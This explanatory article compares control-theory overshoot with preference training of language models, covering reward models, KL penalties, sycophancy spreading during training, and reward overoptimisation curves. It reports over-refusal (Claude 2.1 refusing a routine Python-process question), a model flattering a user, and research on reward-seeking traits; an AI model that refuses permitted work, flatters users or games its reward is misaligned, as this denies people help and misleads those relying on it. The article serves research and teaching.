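# Overshoot and Setpoint Control in the Preference Training of Language Models

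## What feedback control and preference training are

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. People, or models used in their place, judge which of several outputs is better, and the training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. Suppose a team finds that its model agrees with users when they are mistaken, and trains it on comparisons that favour disagreement. The new model corrects mistaken users, but it also disputes other users' correct statements.

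That model is hypothetical, but similar real models exist. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that this kind of training easily goes too far, because the reward it maximises is at best a stand-in for what people want. Lambert's examples include Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which in 2023 refused to explain how to kill Python processes on a server (a routine way of stopping programs), and an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o that praised a user for feeling like a god and a prophet. Lambert adds that the training method alone does not explain the refusals, since the developers had specified a certain balance between safety and other abilities in their data guidelines.

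It is natural to say that such training overshoots, a word control engineers use only for a quantity that passes its target and then turns back toward it. They can state exactly when this happens, and a thermostat has all the parts needed to explain it.

### The control loop

When someone sets a thermostat to 70°F (21°C), that temperature is the setpoint. The room is the plant, the thing being controlled, and a thermometer is the sensor. The error is the setpoint minus the thermometer's reading. A controller turns the error into a command, which the heater, the actuator, carries out. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* use these terms and point out that a thermostat holds the temperature despite disturbances such as opening doors, changing weather and the number of people in the house.

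Gain is how strongly the controller responds to a given error. The cheapest thermostats can only turn the heat on or off, so an error of a tenth of a degree brings the same full heat as an error of ten degrees. The system also has a delay, because heat takes time to reach the thermometer and a radiator stays hot after the boiler goes off. The room therefore keeps warming for a while past 70°F. It then cools, the heater comes on late, and the temperature swings around the setpoint. A good thermostat cuts the heat a little before the room reaches its target.

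All of this describes a closed loop, in which the measured result changes the next correction. Caltech's summary of a control textbook describes a closed loop as systems that influence one another in a cycle, and an open loop as one in which that cycle is broken. A heater left at a setting chosen last winter is an open loop. On a mild day it may heat the room to 75°F and keep it there. The temperature is too high, but it has not overshot in the strict sense, because nothing brings it back down.

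### Proportional, integral, derivative

Most industrial controllers compute their command in the same way. Write e for the error and u for the command:

u(t) = k_p · e(t) + k_i · ∫ e dt + k_d · de/dt

A PID controller has three terms, each with its own gain. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to the rate at which the error is changing. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were PID controllers.

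With the proportional term alone, the controller supplies heat only while there is an error. But on a cold day the room needs a steady supply of heat just to stay at 70°F. So it settles below 70°F, at the temperature where the error makes the controller supply exactly as much heat as the room loses. This remaining gap is called the steady-state error. In Åström and Murray's example process, a gain of k_p leaves a gap of 1/(1 + k_p) of the requested change, so gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. A higher gain shrinks the gap but makes the response swing more, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

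The integral term removes the gap. If the system settled with some error left over, the accumulated error would keep growing and the command would grow with it, so the system would not have settled. Any steady state must therefore have zero error. Åström and Murray stress that this argument does not require the process to be linear, only that a steady state exists. There may be no steady state, since a high enough integral gain makes the system oscillate.

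Derivative action, added to the proportional term, makes the controller respond to the error expected a short time ahead if the present trend continues. The controller therefore pushes less as it nears the target, which damps oscillation. Derivative action also amplifies measurement noise, which is one reason engineers often leave it out. Among controllers for boilers and turbines in Guangdong, China, 94.4% had only proportional and integral terms.

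Integral action can cause a failure called windup. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control, set to 20 metres per second, that meets a steep hill five seconds into the run. Even a fully open throttle cannot hold the speed, and the accumulated error grows while the car is too slow. The car is back at its set speed after 25 seconds, but the integral term is then so large that the commanded throttle exceeds what the engine has. The throttle therefore stays fully open, and the car runs well past the target speed before settling at 40 seconds. Feeding the difference between the commanded and available throttle back into the integral removes the large overshoot.

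Windup is probably the concept in elementary control theory closest to the everyday story of training that went too far, in which a correction builds up over a long run of complaints and continues after the fault has gone. But the comparison is more than a figure of speech only if something in the training process accumulates past errors.

### The second-order equation

The standard mathematical picture of overshoot is the equation

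x'' + 2ζωx' + ω²x = ω²r

Here x is the measured quantity, r is the setpoint, and the primes stand for rates of change over time. The equation also describes a weight on a spring. The term ω²(r − x) pulls x toward the setpoint, and the pull grows with the distance. The term 2ζωx' is friction, which resists motion in either direction. The natural frequency ω sets how fast x moves, and the damping ratio ζ sets the amount of friction relative to the pull.

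Start the system at rest at x = 0 and switch the setpoint to r. If ζ is below 1, the solution is

x(t) = r · [1 − e^(−ζωt) · (cos ω_d t + (ζω/ω_d) · sin ω_d t)], with ω_d = ω√(1 − ζ²)

This is a wave inside a shrinking envelope. To find its highest point, the University of Illinois notes differentiate it. The rate of change is proportional to e^(−ζωt) · sin ω_d t, which first returns to zero at t = π/ω_d. At that moment the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, which leaves x = r · (1 + e^(−ζωπ/ω_d)). The overshoot, as a fraction of the requested change, is therefore exactly

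exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

The overshoot is 53% at ζ = 0.2 and 16% at ζ = 0.5, and there is none at ζ = 1 or above. If a room obeyed the equation and its setpoint were raised from 60°F to 70°F, the temperature at ζ = 0.2 would peak at 75.3°F, dip to about 67.2°F, and continue to swing by smaller and smaller amounts. At ζ = 0.5 the peak would be 71.6°F.

The natural frequency no longer appears in the formula, so halving the speed of the whole system makes the peak arrive later but doesn't change its height. *Second-order performance*, a set of online course notes, also uses the formula in reverse, inferring a damping ratio of about 0.4 from a graph whose first peak is 25% above the final level. Calling a training run underdamped in more than a loose sense requires a curve of that kind, with a peak, a return and a level at which the behaviour settles.

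If a room simply stores heat and its heater and thermometer respond instantly, a proportional controller warms it to its resting temperature without overshooting, however high the gain. Second-order behaviour needs two quantities that carry over from one moment to the next, such as the position and speed of the weight on the spring. An integral term can supply the second quantity, because the accumulated error also carries over, so a high-gain controller can cause oscillation in a process that has none of its own. For a process with a single store under integral control, a design rule in Åström and Murray gives a damping ratio of 0.71 and an overshoot of 4%. Quadrupling the gain halves the damping ratio to 0.35 and raises the overshoot to about 30%.

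### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by drawing one token after another. Its first training, on a vast body of text, teaches it to continue documents. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

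OpenAI published the classic recipe for those later stages in 2022, for its model InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tune the base model on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond to a prompt and not merely continue the text. The model then writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better. People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3 out of 10, but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer.

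A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give any response a single score. In the usual set-up, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that either will be chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a hundred points to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. For InstructGPT, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.

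The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. InstructGPT was trained on about 31,000 prompts in this stage. The full process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

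Standard RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways that matter for the comparison with control. As Lambert points out, a response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward model scores the whole response rather than each step. When a thermostat switches on the heater, by contrast, its next decision starts from a warmer room. In RLHF, only the weights and any running averages that the optimiser (the algorithm that computes the weight changes) keeps carry over from one training step to the next, so any dynamics would have to arise there.

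The score that training can measure is a proxy reward. To tell whether a model has really improved, researchers need a better measure, such as fresh human ratings, and they call the result the gold reward. Optimising the proxy reward hard enough leads to overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

To limit the damage, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which the reinforcement learning started, the reference model, and charge the trained model for moving away from it. The objective becomes

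maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, and E stands for the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take responses that the trained model writes, ask how much more likely each one is under the trained model than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical models are zero nats apart.

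In the contrarian example, suppose the reference model disagrees with mistaken users in 10% of its responses. If training changes only this rate, raising it to 30% moves the model 0.15 nats from the reference on those prompts, and raising it to 100% moves it 2.3 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the larger move is 0.23, so the move improves the training objective only if it raises average reward by more than 0.23 points.

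A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which leaves less room to increase reward. Teams usually pick a constant β before training, but some methods treat it as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight adjusted during training until the model meets a stated limit. For a fixed β, the objective's optimal solution has an exact formula, which makes it easier to work out how the penalty affects a particular behaviour.

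Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains on the recorded pairs, changing the weights to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model.

During any of these procedures, the team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, and releases one of them as the final model. Lambert describes the common practice as running reinforcement learning until performance stops improving and then serving the result. The team can run every checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts and measure the share of outputs that show a given behaviour, called the behaviour rate. In the opening example, two rates would be worth plotting over the course of training: how often the model disagrees with users who are wrong, and how often it disagrees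 with users who are right.

### Matching the parts

Control theorists have applied their vocabulary to neural networks before, sometimes in a different sense. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe training a network as an "open-loop control design problem". There, the weights are the control input and "time" runs from the network's first layer to its last, so the phrase does not settle whether training forms a feedback loop from one training step to the next.

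Two processes could count as such a loop. Within a training run, scores lead to weight updates, and the updated model produces the next responses to be scored. Between runs, people inspect a finished model, find something they dislike, and change the data or settings for the next run. The second process is far slower, with a delay of weeks or months.

Most of the parts have a plausible counterpart in at least one of the two, but the setpoint does not. Lambert also uses a thermostat to explain reinforcement learning. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, so the target is written into the reward. The KL-penalised objective contains no such number for disagreement, refusal or length, which is why the first row of the table is doubtful.

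| Part of a control loop | In the thermostat | In preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 70°F on the dial | The intended behaviour rate. **Doubtful:** the team may have one in mind, but the standard objective does not contain it |
| Plant | The room | The model and the behaviour it produces |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The reward model within a run; an evaluation on fixed prompts between runs |
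| Error | Setpoint minus reading | Intended rate minus measured rate, if there is an intended rate |
| Controller | The rule that turns error into a command | The training algorithm within a run; the team's decisions between runs |
| Gain | Heat supplied per degree of error | How far the weights, or the team's next data mix, move in response to a given result |
| Actuator | Heater | Weight update |
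| Delay | Time for heat to reach the thermometer | Time between a change in behaviour and the measurement that reveals it |
| Disturbance | An open door, a cold night | New kinds of users and prompts |

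## Whether a preference-training run has a target it can overshoot

Training can overshoot in the engineer's sense only if it has a setpoint, or target value. Several authors propose treating alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, as a control problem, but they differ on what serves as the setpoint.

### Proposals to treat alignment as control

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to alignment research, which too often consists of observations about particular models that don't carry over to others. Perrier divides the places where people can exert control into ten layers, from hardware up to government policy, and works a toy example on two of them, training and behaviour:

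w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c · w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the controller's update to them, and y is a score for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The list c, which is given to the controller, converts the weights into the score. The controller is designed to minimize a running total of (y − y*)², where y* is the target score, plus penalties for large weights and large updates. It receives only the noisy score, so it estimates the weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring hidden quantities from noisy measurements.

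This example has a setpoint because Perrier specifies one. Its updates come from a controller designed around that target, whereas updates in RLHF come from the gradient of a reward, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the reward fastest. The example therefore describes how someone might build a training process, not how existing ones work. The target appears in the example's cost function but not in the resulting control law, which makes every update a fixed multiple of the estimated weights and so drives them toward zero. That is correct only if zero represents weights that already meet the target. The example also assumes that the score is a linear function of the weights, but a behaviour rate can't be linear over its whole range because it is bounded at 0 and 100%.

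*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), goes further and describes existing RLHF as a control loop in which reinforcement learning is the controller, the model is the system it controls, and human feedback provides the signal. Each run does contain a loop, but people give their judgements before the reinforcement learning begins and the reward model then stays fixed, so nobody revises the signal in response to results during the run. The survey also credits RLHF with error correction, but an error is a distance from a target, and a reward of 3.2 does not measure such a distance. The open-loop description that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues give does not include a behaviour rate either. In that description, training picks the weights that minimise a loss (a measure of how badly the network does) on a fixed data set.

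Other advocates of control have in mind models that keep learning after their initial training. They argue that no launch angle is exact enough to carry an unguided rocket to Mars, but a craft that keeps measuring and correcting its course will get there. For a model, evaluations would provide the measurements and further fine-tuning the corrections. Developers could pause the model after each round of learning, so slow evaluations would do no harm.

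Critics reply that people have only a vague idea of the values they want a model to have, and no reliable way to measure how far a given model is from them. If they had such a measure, the critics add, they would hardly need control theory, since training could follow the gradient straight to the target. A controller is also limited by the accuracy of its sensor. If an evaluation undercounts a behaviour by ten percentage points, a perfect controller set to 30% will hold the true rate at 40%.

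A related objection is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that this affects every method that optimises something, and that control theory at least has techniques designed for uncertain models and adversarial conditions. The reply is fair up to a point, but designing for the worst case usually requires some bound on how wrong the sensor can be, and nobody has such a bound for something as broad as good values.

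The objection is much weaker for the behaviours that people most often complain about, such as long responses and refusals. Words are easy to count, refusals are not much harder, and a team can decide how many of each it wants. It is harder to establish whether the training uses that number at all.

### One behaviour under a constant reward

Suppose 10% of a model's replies end with a follow-up question, and its developers want 30%. The people who compare replies slightly prefer the ones with a question, so the reward model scores those replies higher by an average of Δr.

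Write p for the behaviour rate and z for its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at a rate of 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Treat z as the only thing training can change. The average reward is then a constant plus Δr · p, and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Gradient ascent moves z in whichever direction raises the average reward, at a speed proportional to the learning rate η:

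dz/dt = ηΔr · p(1 − p)

The right-hand side is positive at every rate between 0 and 100%, so the behaviour rate p keeps rising toward 100%. The equation has an exact solution, in which 2z + e^z − e^(−z) grows by ηΔr per step. With ηΔr = 0.1, p passes 30% after about 97 steps, 50% after 133, 90% after 266 and 99% after 1,215.

Nothing changes when the rate reaches the developers' intended 30% at step 97, because that number isn't in the equation. If they stop at step 266 and find that nine in ten replies end with a question, they may well say that the training overshot, although the rate was still rising. Doubling the learning rate would halve all these times without changing the final rate. The size of Δr also affects only the speed, while its sign determines whether the rate approaches 100% or zero.

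Adjusting the scores can't fix this as long as they depend only on whether a reply contains a question. Whatever the two scores are, the average reward is a linear function of p, so unless the scores are equal, it is highest at one end of p's range. Real reward models also take the prompt into account. If a reward model scored questions higher only where they help, training might produce an overall rate of 30% through many separate good choices, even though the reward model doesn't contain that number. A reward model that scored questions slightly higher in general would push the rate up on every prompt.

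A KL penalty gives the climb a resting level below 100%, but β and Δr determine that level, regardless of what the developers intended. In principle, a run could overshoot this resting level and then return to it, but the level may be far from 30%.

How far training moves a behaviour also depends on how common the behaviour was at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and the factor p(1 − p) produces a similar effect here, because a model that rarely shows a behaviour is rarely rewarded for it. After 300 steps with the same reward advantage, a behaviour that started at 10% has reached 92%, while one that started at 1% has reached 1.4%.

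### Traits that spread without a target

A small language model has shown the same kind of one-way climb. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most prompts included an answer suggested by "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer matched an answer key. Although this reward did not come from anyone's preferences, the weight updates work the same way as in preference training.

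The experimenters made the suggestions correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and ran a control with no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, they gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether the answers changed when the suggestion did. By the end, models trained on suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Suggestions had almost no effect on the other models.

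No condition settled in the middle, which fits the one-behaviour model. In that account, Δr would be the accuracy of the suggestions minus the accuracy of the language model's own arithmetic. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. If the language model's own answers were right between 25% and 50% of the time, Δr was positive in exactly the conditions where sycophancy took over. A language model that relied on the suggestions only as far as their accuracy warranted would have behaved differently, but the reward had no term for that.

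Soubki and colleagues account for such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average across generations:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

T is the average level of the trait, and s is its level in a particular output. The weighting ω is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The second term covers changes in how a given output scores. It is zero for a trait that can be judged from the output alone, since a sycophantic answer is sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. That leaves only the covariance between ω and s, so such a trait becomes more common if the update, on average, makes the outputs that show it more likely, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

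In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on the answer's hidden quality. Over the course of 2,000 updates, a trait that tended to accompany high quality increased, and one that tended to accompany low quality decreased. For the arithmetic models, the sum of the covariances over the run was within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy, on a scale where 1 means the answer always follows the suggestion.

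The Price equation is exact because it is an accounting identity. As Soubki and colleagues point out, it cannot forecast a run without further assumptions about how the model will change. The one-behaviour model assumes, very crudely, that Δr stays constant.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a framework for measuring what drives such changes. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to help developers find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and address it, and to help researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

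One prediction is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. A reader of *Physics of RL* added that what the model learns on one kind of task must also carry over to the others.

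For training to contain a setpoint, the pressure on the behaviour would have to push its rate up when the rate is below the intended 30% and down when it is above.

### Putting the target into the objective

Now replace the constant reward with −(p − p*)², where p* is the intended rate. This is a score for the whole batch of replies, since no single reply has a rate of 30%. Gradient ascent gives

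dz/dt = 2η(p* − p) · p(1 − p)

The pressure now reverses at p*. If the rate starts at 10% and p* = 30%, it rises, slows as it nears 30%, and settles there without passing it. To overshoot, the rate would have to be still rising when it reached 30%, but the equation makes its speed there zero. So a target is not enough to make a system overshoot. Like the room with an instant heater and thermometer, the model so far has only one quantity that carries over from one moment to the next.

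Real training moves in steps, though, and a step can be too long. Near its minimum, a smooth loss looks like a parabola, (h/2)e², where e is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is he, so a step of gradient descent subtracts ηhe from the error:

e(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · e(t)

At ηh = 0.5, each step halves the error. At ηh = 1.5, each step also halves the error but reverses its sign, so the system alternates between sides of the target as it converges. When ηh is above 2, each step enlarges the error and the system diverges.

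In the follow-up-question example with p* = 30%, h is about 0.088, and the rate can begin to oscillate around the target once η exceeds about 11. At η = 17, successive steps take the rate from 10% to 17%, 27.7%, 31.0%, 29.5% and 30.2%. It overshoots the target by about one percentage point, a twentieth of the intended change.

Momentum causes far larger swings. Many optimisers move the weights by a running sum of past gradients in which older ones gradually fade:

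v(t+1) = μ · v(t) − ηh · e(t), then e(t+1) = e(t) + v(t+1)

The running sum v is the second quantity that carries over, like the velocity of the weight on a spring. The error oscillates when ηh exceeds (1 − √μ)², which is only 0.0026 for μ = 0.9. At ηh = 0.1, plain gradient descent would remove a tenth of the error per step and never cross the target. With momentum at the same μ, an error that starts at 1 crosses zero on the fifth step and reaches −0.60 on the ninth before it turns back.

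Delay has a similar effect. Within a run, it can occur when the scored responses come from an older copy of the weights. Between releases, the delay is much longer. If each step uses the error from one step earlier and ηh is 0.5, an error of 1 goes to 0.5, then 0, then −0.25, because the third step still corrects for the earlier error of 0.5 even though the current error is 0.

| Update rule | The error swings past zero when ηh is above | The error grows without limit when ηh is above |
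|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient descent with momentum of 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.8 |
| Plain, with gradients one step old | 0.25 | 1 |
| Plain, with gradients ten steps old | 0.035 | 0.15 |

Under the constant reward, a high learning rate, heavy momentum and stale data do not make the rate reverse. The gradient is positive at every rate, so a longer step raises the rate further, a running sum of gradients stays positive, and an old gradient still points upward. A run with all three could end with the model asking a question after almost every reply without having overshot anything.

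### Optimisers as controllers

A more literal way to find a controller in training is to look at the optimiser. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes two earlier attempts, which classify gradient descent differently. Hu and Lessard treated the gradient as the quantity that a controller is meant to drive to zero, and concluded that plain gradient descent is integral control. They linked a more elaborate form of momentum to PID control. An and colleagues classed plain gradient descent as proportional control and momentum as proportional-integral control. They then added a derivative term, based on the change in the gradient, and used the resulting PID optimiser to improve the training of deep convolutional networks.

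The two mappings can both be right, depending on what counts as the controller's command. If the command is the weights themselves, gradient descent is integral control, because the weights are their starting values plus all the updates so far. Plain gradient descent is proportional control if the command is the change in the weights, since each change is a multiple of the current gradient. Momentum then adds an integral part, because it includes a decaying sum of past gradients.

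Windup requires an accumulated error, and training accumulates one in both mappings. That error is the gradient of the loss, with a setpoint of zero, not the gap between the intended and actual behaviour rates. In the constant-reward model, the gradient is Δr · p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 100%. The optimiser, seen as a controller, therefore gets closer to its setpoint as follow-up questions spread to every reply.

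### Evidence for a true overshoot

A true overshoot requires a target within the training loop, so that the pressure on the behaviour reverses at the intended level. The behaviour rate must pass that level and then turn back toward it. The amount of overshoot should also change with the gain or the delay, for example when a team halves the learning rate or scores fresher responses.

Some reinforcement learning meets all of these conditions. Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots under a limit on hazardous behaviour, with a penalty that adjusted to the violations so far. The violations swung around the limit, and adding proportional and derivative control damped the swings.

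A rise and a return are not enough to show that a training run has a target. Suppose a model writes poor, decent and excellent replies, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and starting shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. Each update multiplies the probability of each kind by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Decent replies first displace poor ones, and their share rises from 9% to about 32%. Then excellent replies displace decent ones, and the decent share falls toward zero. Someone who wanted a 20% share and plotted only decent replies would see the curve pass 20% and return, although the process has no target. Smaller updates would stretch the curve but leave the peak at about 32%, so changing the gain, here the update size, can distinguish this process from one with a target. Likewise, the rise and fall of gold reward during overoptimisation does not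 necessarily mean that it has a setpoint.

A plateau is also weak evidence that a run has a target. Soubki and colleagues tracked patterns in the internal activity of a larger model while it trained on word problems. Nobody had chosen a level for the patterns associated with correct answers at the start, yet these generally grew stronger and then levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates, while the model's accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

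If the sensor is biased, as with the evaluation that undercounts by ten points, the behaviour settles at the wrong level and stays there. Reducing the gain makes the system take longer to reach that level. Only a better measurement, such as a careful count by people who don't rely on the evaluation, will reveal the mistake.

Sampling noise alone can produce an apparent peak and return. If the true rate is 30% and a team checks 200 independent replies, the measured rate will typically be off by about three percentage points. The highest of 20 such measurements will probably be well above 30%, and the next one will probably be lower, even if the model hasn't changed. To distinguish the one-point overshoot in the example above from chance, the team would need roughly 17,000 replies from each checkpoint. It would also have to repeat the training run with different random seeds, because the updates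 depend on which prompts and responses are sampled.

Finally, a team may exceed its target on purpose. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model a trainer who can prescribe an agent's actions in only some situations. The agent follows its training there, and elsewhere acts on a general bias that the training has partly shifted. Suppose a model's praise is 10 points too high on every kind of prompt, and half of any correction carries over to prompts outside the training set. A 10-point correction would fix the trained prompts but leave the others 5 points too high, while fixing the others would take a 20-point correction, which would leave the trained prompts 10 points too low. The best correction is between 10 and 20 points, so the trainer should over-correct on the trained prompts.

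This result depends on what the trainer assumes. Gao and Wolitzky find that under-correction, or even no training, can be best under a more pessimistic objective. But where over-correction is the right policy, an evaluation that uses only the trained prompts will show a behaviour well past its ideal level, even though the training did what its designers wanted. The designers can check whether it did by measuring the behaviour on prompts that the training never covered.

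## How quality rises and then falls as a reward model is optimised

Overoptimisation is probably the most carefully measured way for preference training to go too far. The gold reward, which measures quality, climbs to a peak and then drops. Its curve looks much like the temperature of a room that passes 70°F and cools again, except that nobody wants the gold reward to come back down. Whether the curve has anything to do with overshoot depends on why the reward starts to fall.

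### A model in place of the human judges

Measuring the curve with people is expensive because each point requires many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so each was simpler than the gold model it imitated, just as a reward model is presumably simpler than the human judges it imitates.

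They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the one the proxy scores highest becomes the answer. This involves no further training of the language model. The gold model scored the results of both methods, but its scores did not influence the optimisation.

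With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. One question from the best-of-n runs was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Single questions are noisier than the average over many, however, and at n = 30,000 the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this above the sponge, so it evidently makes mistakes on riddles. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people really want.

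### Two laws and their peaks

To compare runs, they plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses by proxy score from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best). Picking the best of n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the picked responses gives

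KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A different formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, with the initial model's average set to zero. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward grows at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain.

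The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 147 responses per prompt.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence in nats | Gold reward (made-up coefficients) |
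|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses, and the curve is so flat near its peak that a team could pass the peak without noticing. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak's value of d, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning law, it falls to zero at e times the peak's value of d, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

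Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the rest of the curve well. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start, where its slope is infinite.

β fell fairly smoothly as proxies got larger, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the reinforcement learning law, the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on 1/β, so a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way. With α = 1 and a made-up β of 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20 nats. Cutting β by a quarter, to 0.3, moves it to 106 nats. In the best-of-n law, the same cut raises the peak's KL divergence by only 78%.

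More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since fitted one that links the amount of data to a suitable KL budget (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026).

### Why random error is not enough

A proxy that makes mistakes will disappoint whoever trusts it, but it needn't make things worse. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Someone who picks responses with high proxy scores is picking partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gold score is

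E[gold | proxy] = proxy · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

with both scores measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, a response two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average in quality. At four points on the proxy, it is two points better. The gold score always falls short of the proxy's promise, and it never declines.

The formula still holds approximately if the noise isn't bell-shaped but stays within narrow bounds. It fails if the noise is mostly small but occasionally enormous, because the highest proxy scores may then go to ordinary responses with huge errors. The gain can then shrink back toward zero, but the average quality of the picked responses can't drop below the starting level, because with any independent noise a better response is at least as likely to be picked as a worse one.

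Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy would learn that longer is better. The language model would then write answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helped. The proxy's error would be systematic, and it would grow as training pushed the model towards longer answers.

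Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this more directly. They sorted the responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning by whether each contained a token with no support, at that point in the text, in the proxy reward model's training data. On pairs of supported responses, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time, about as often as on its ordinary test set. On pairs of unsupported responses, it agreed 58.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so the language model increasingly wrote the kind of response that the proxy judged least reliably.

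### The same hump without a reward model

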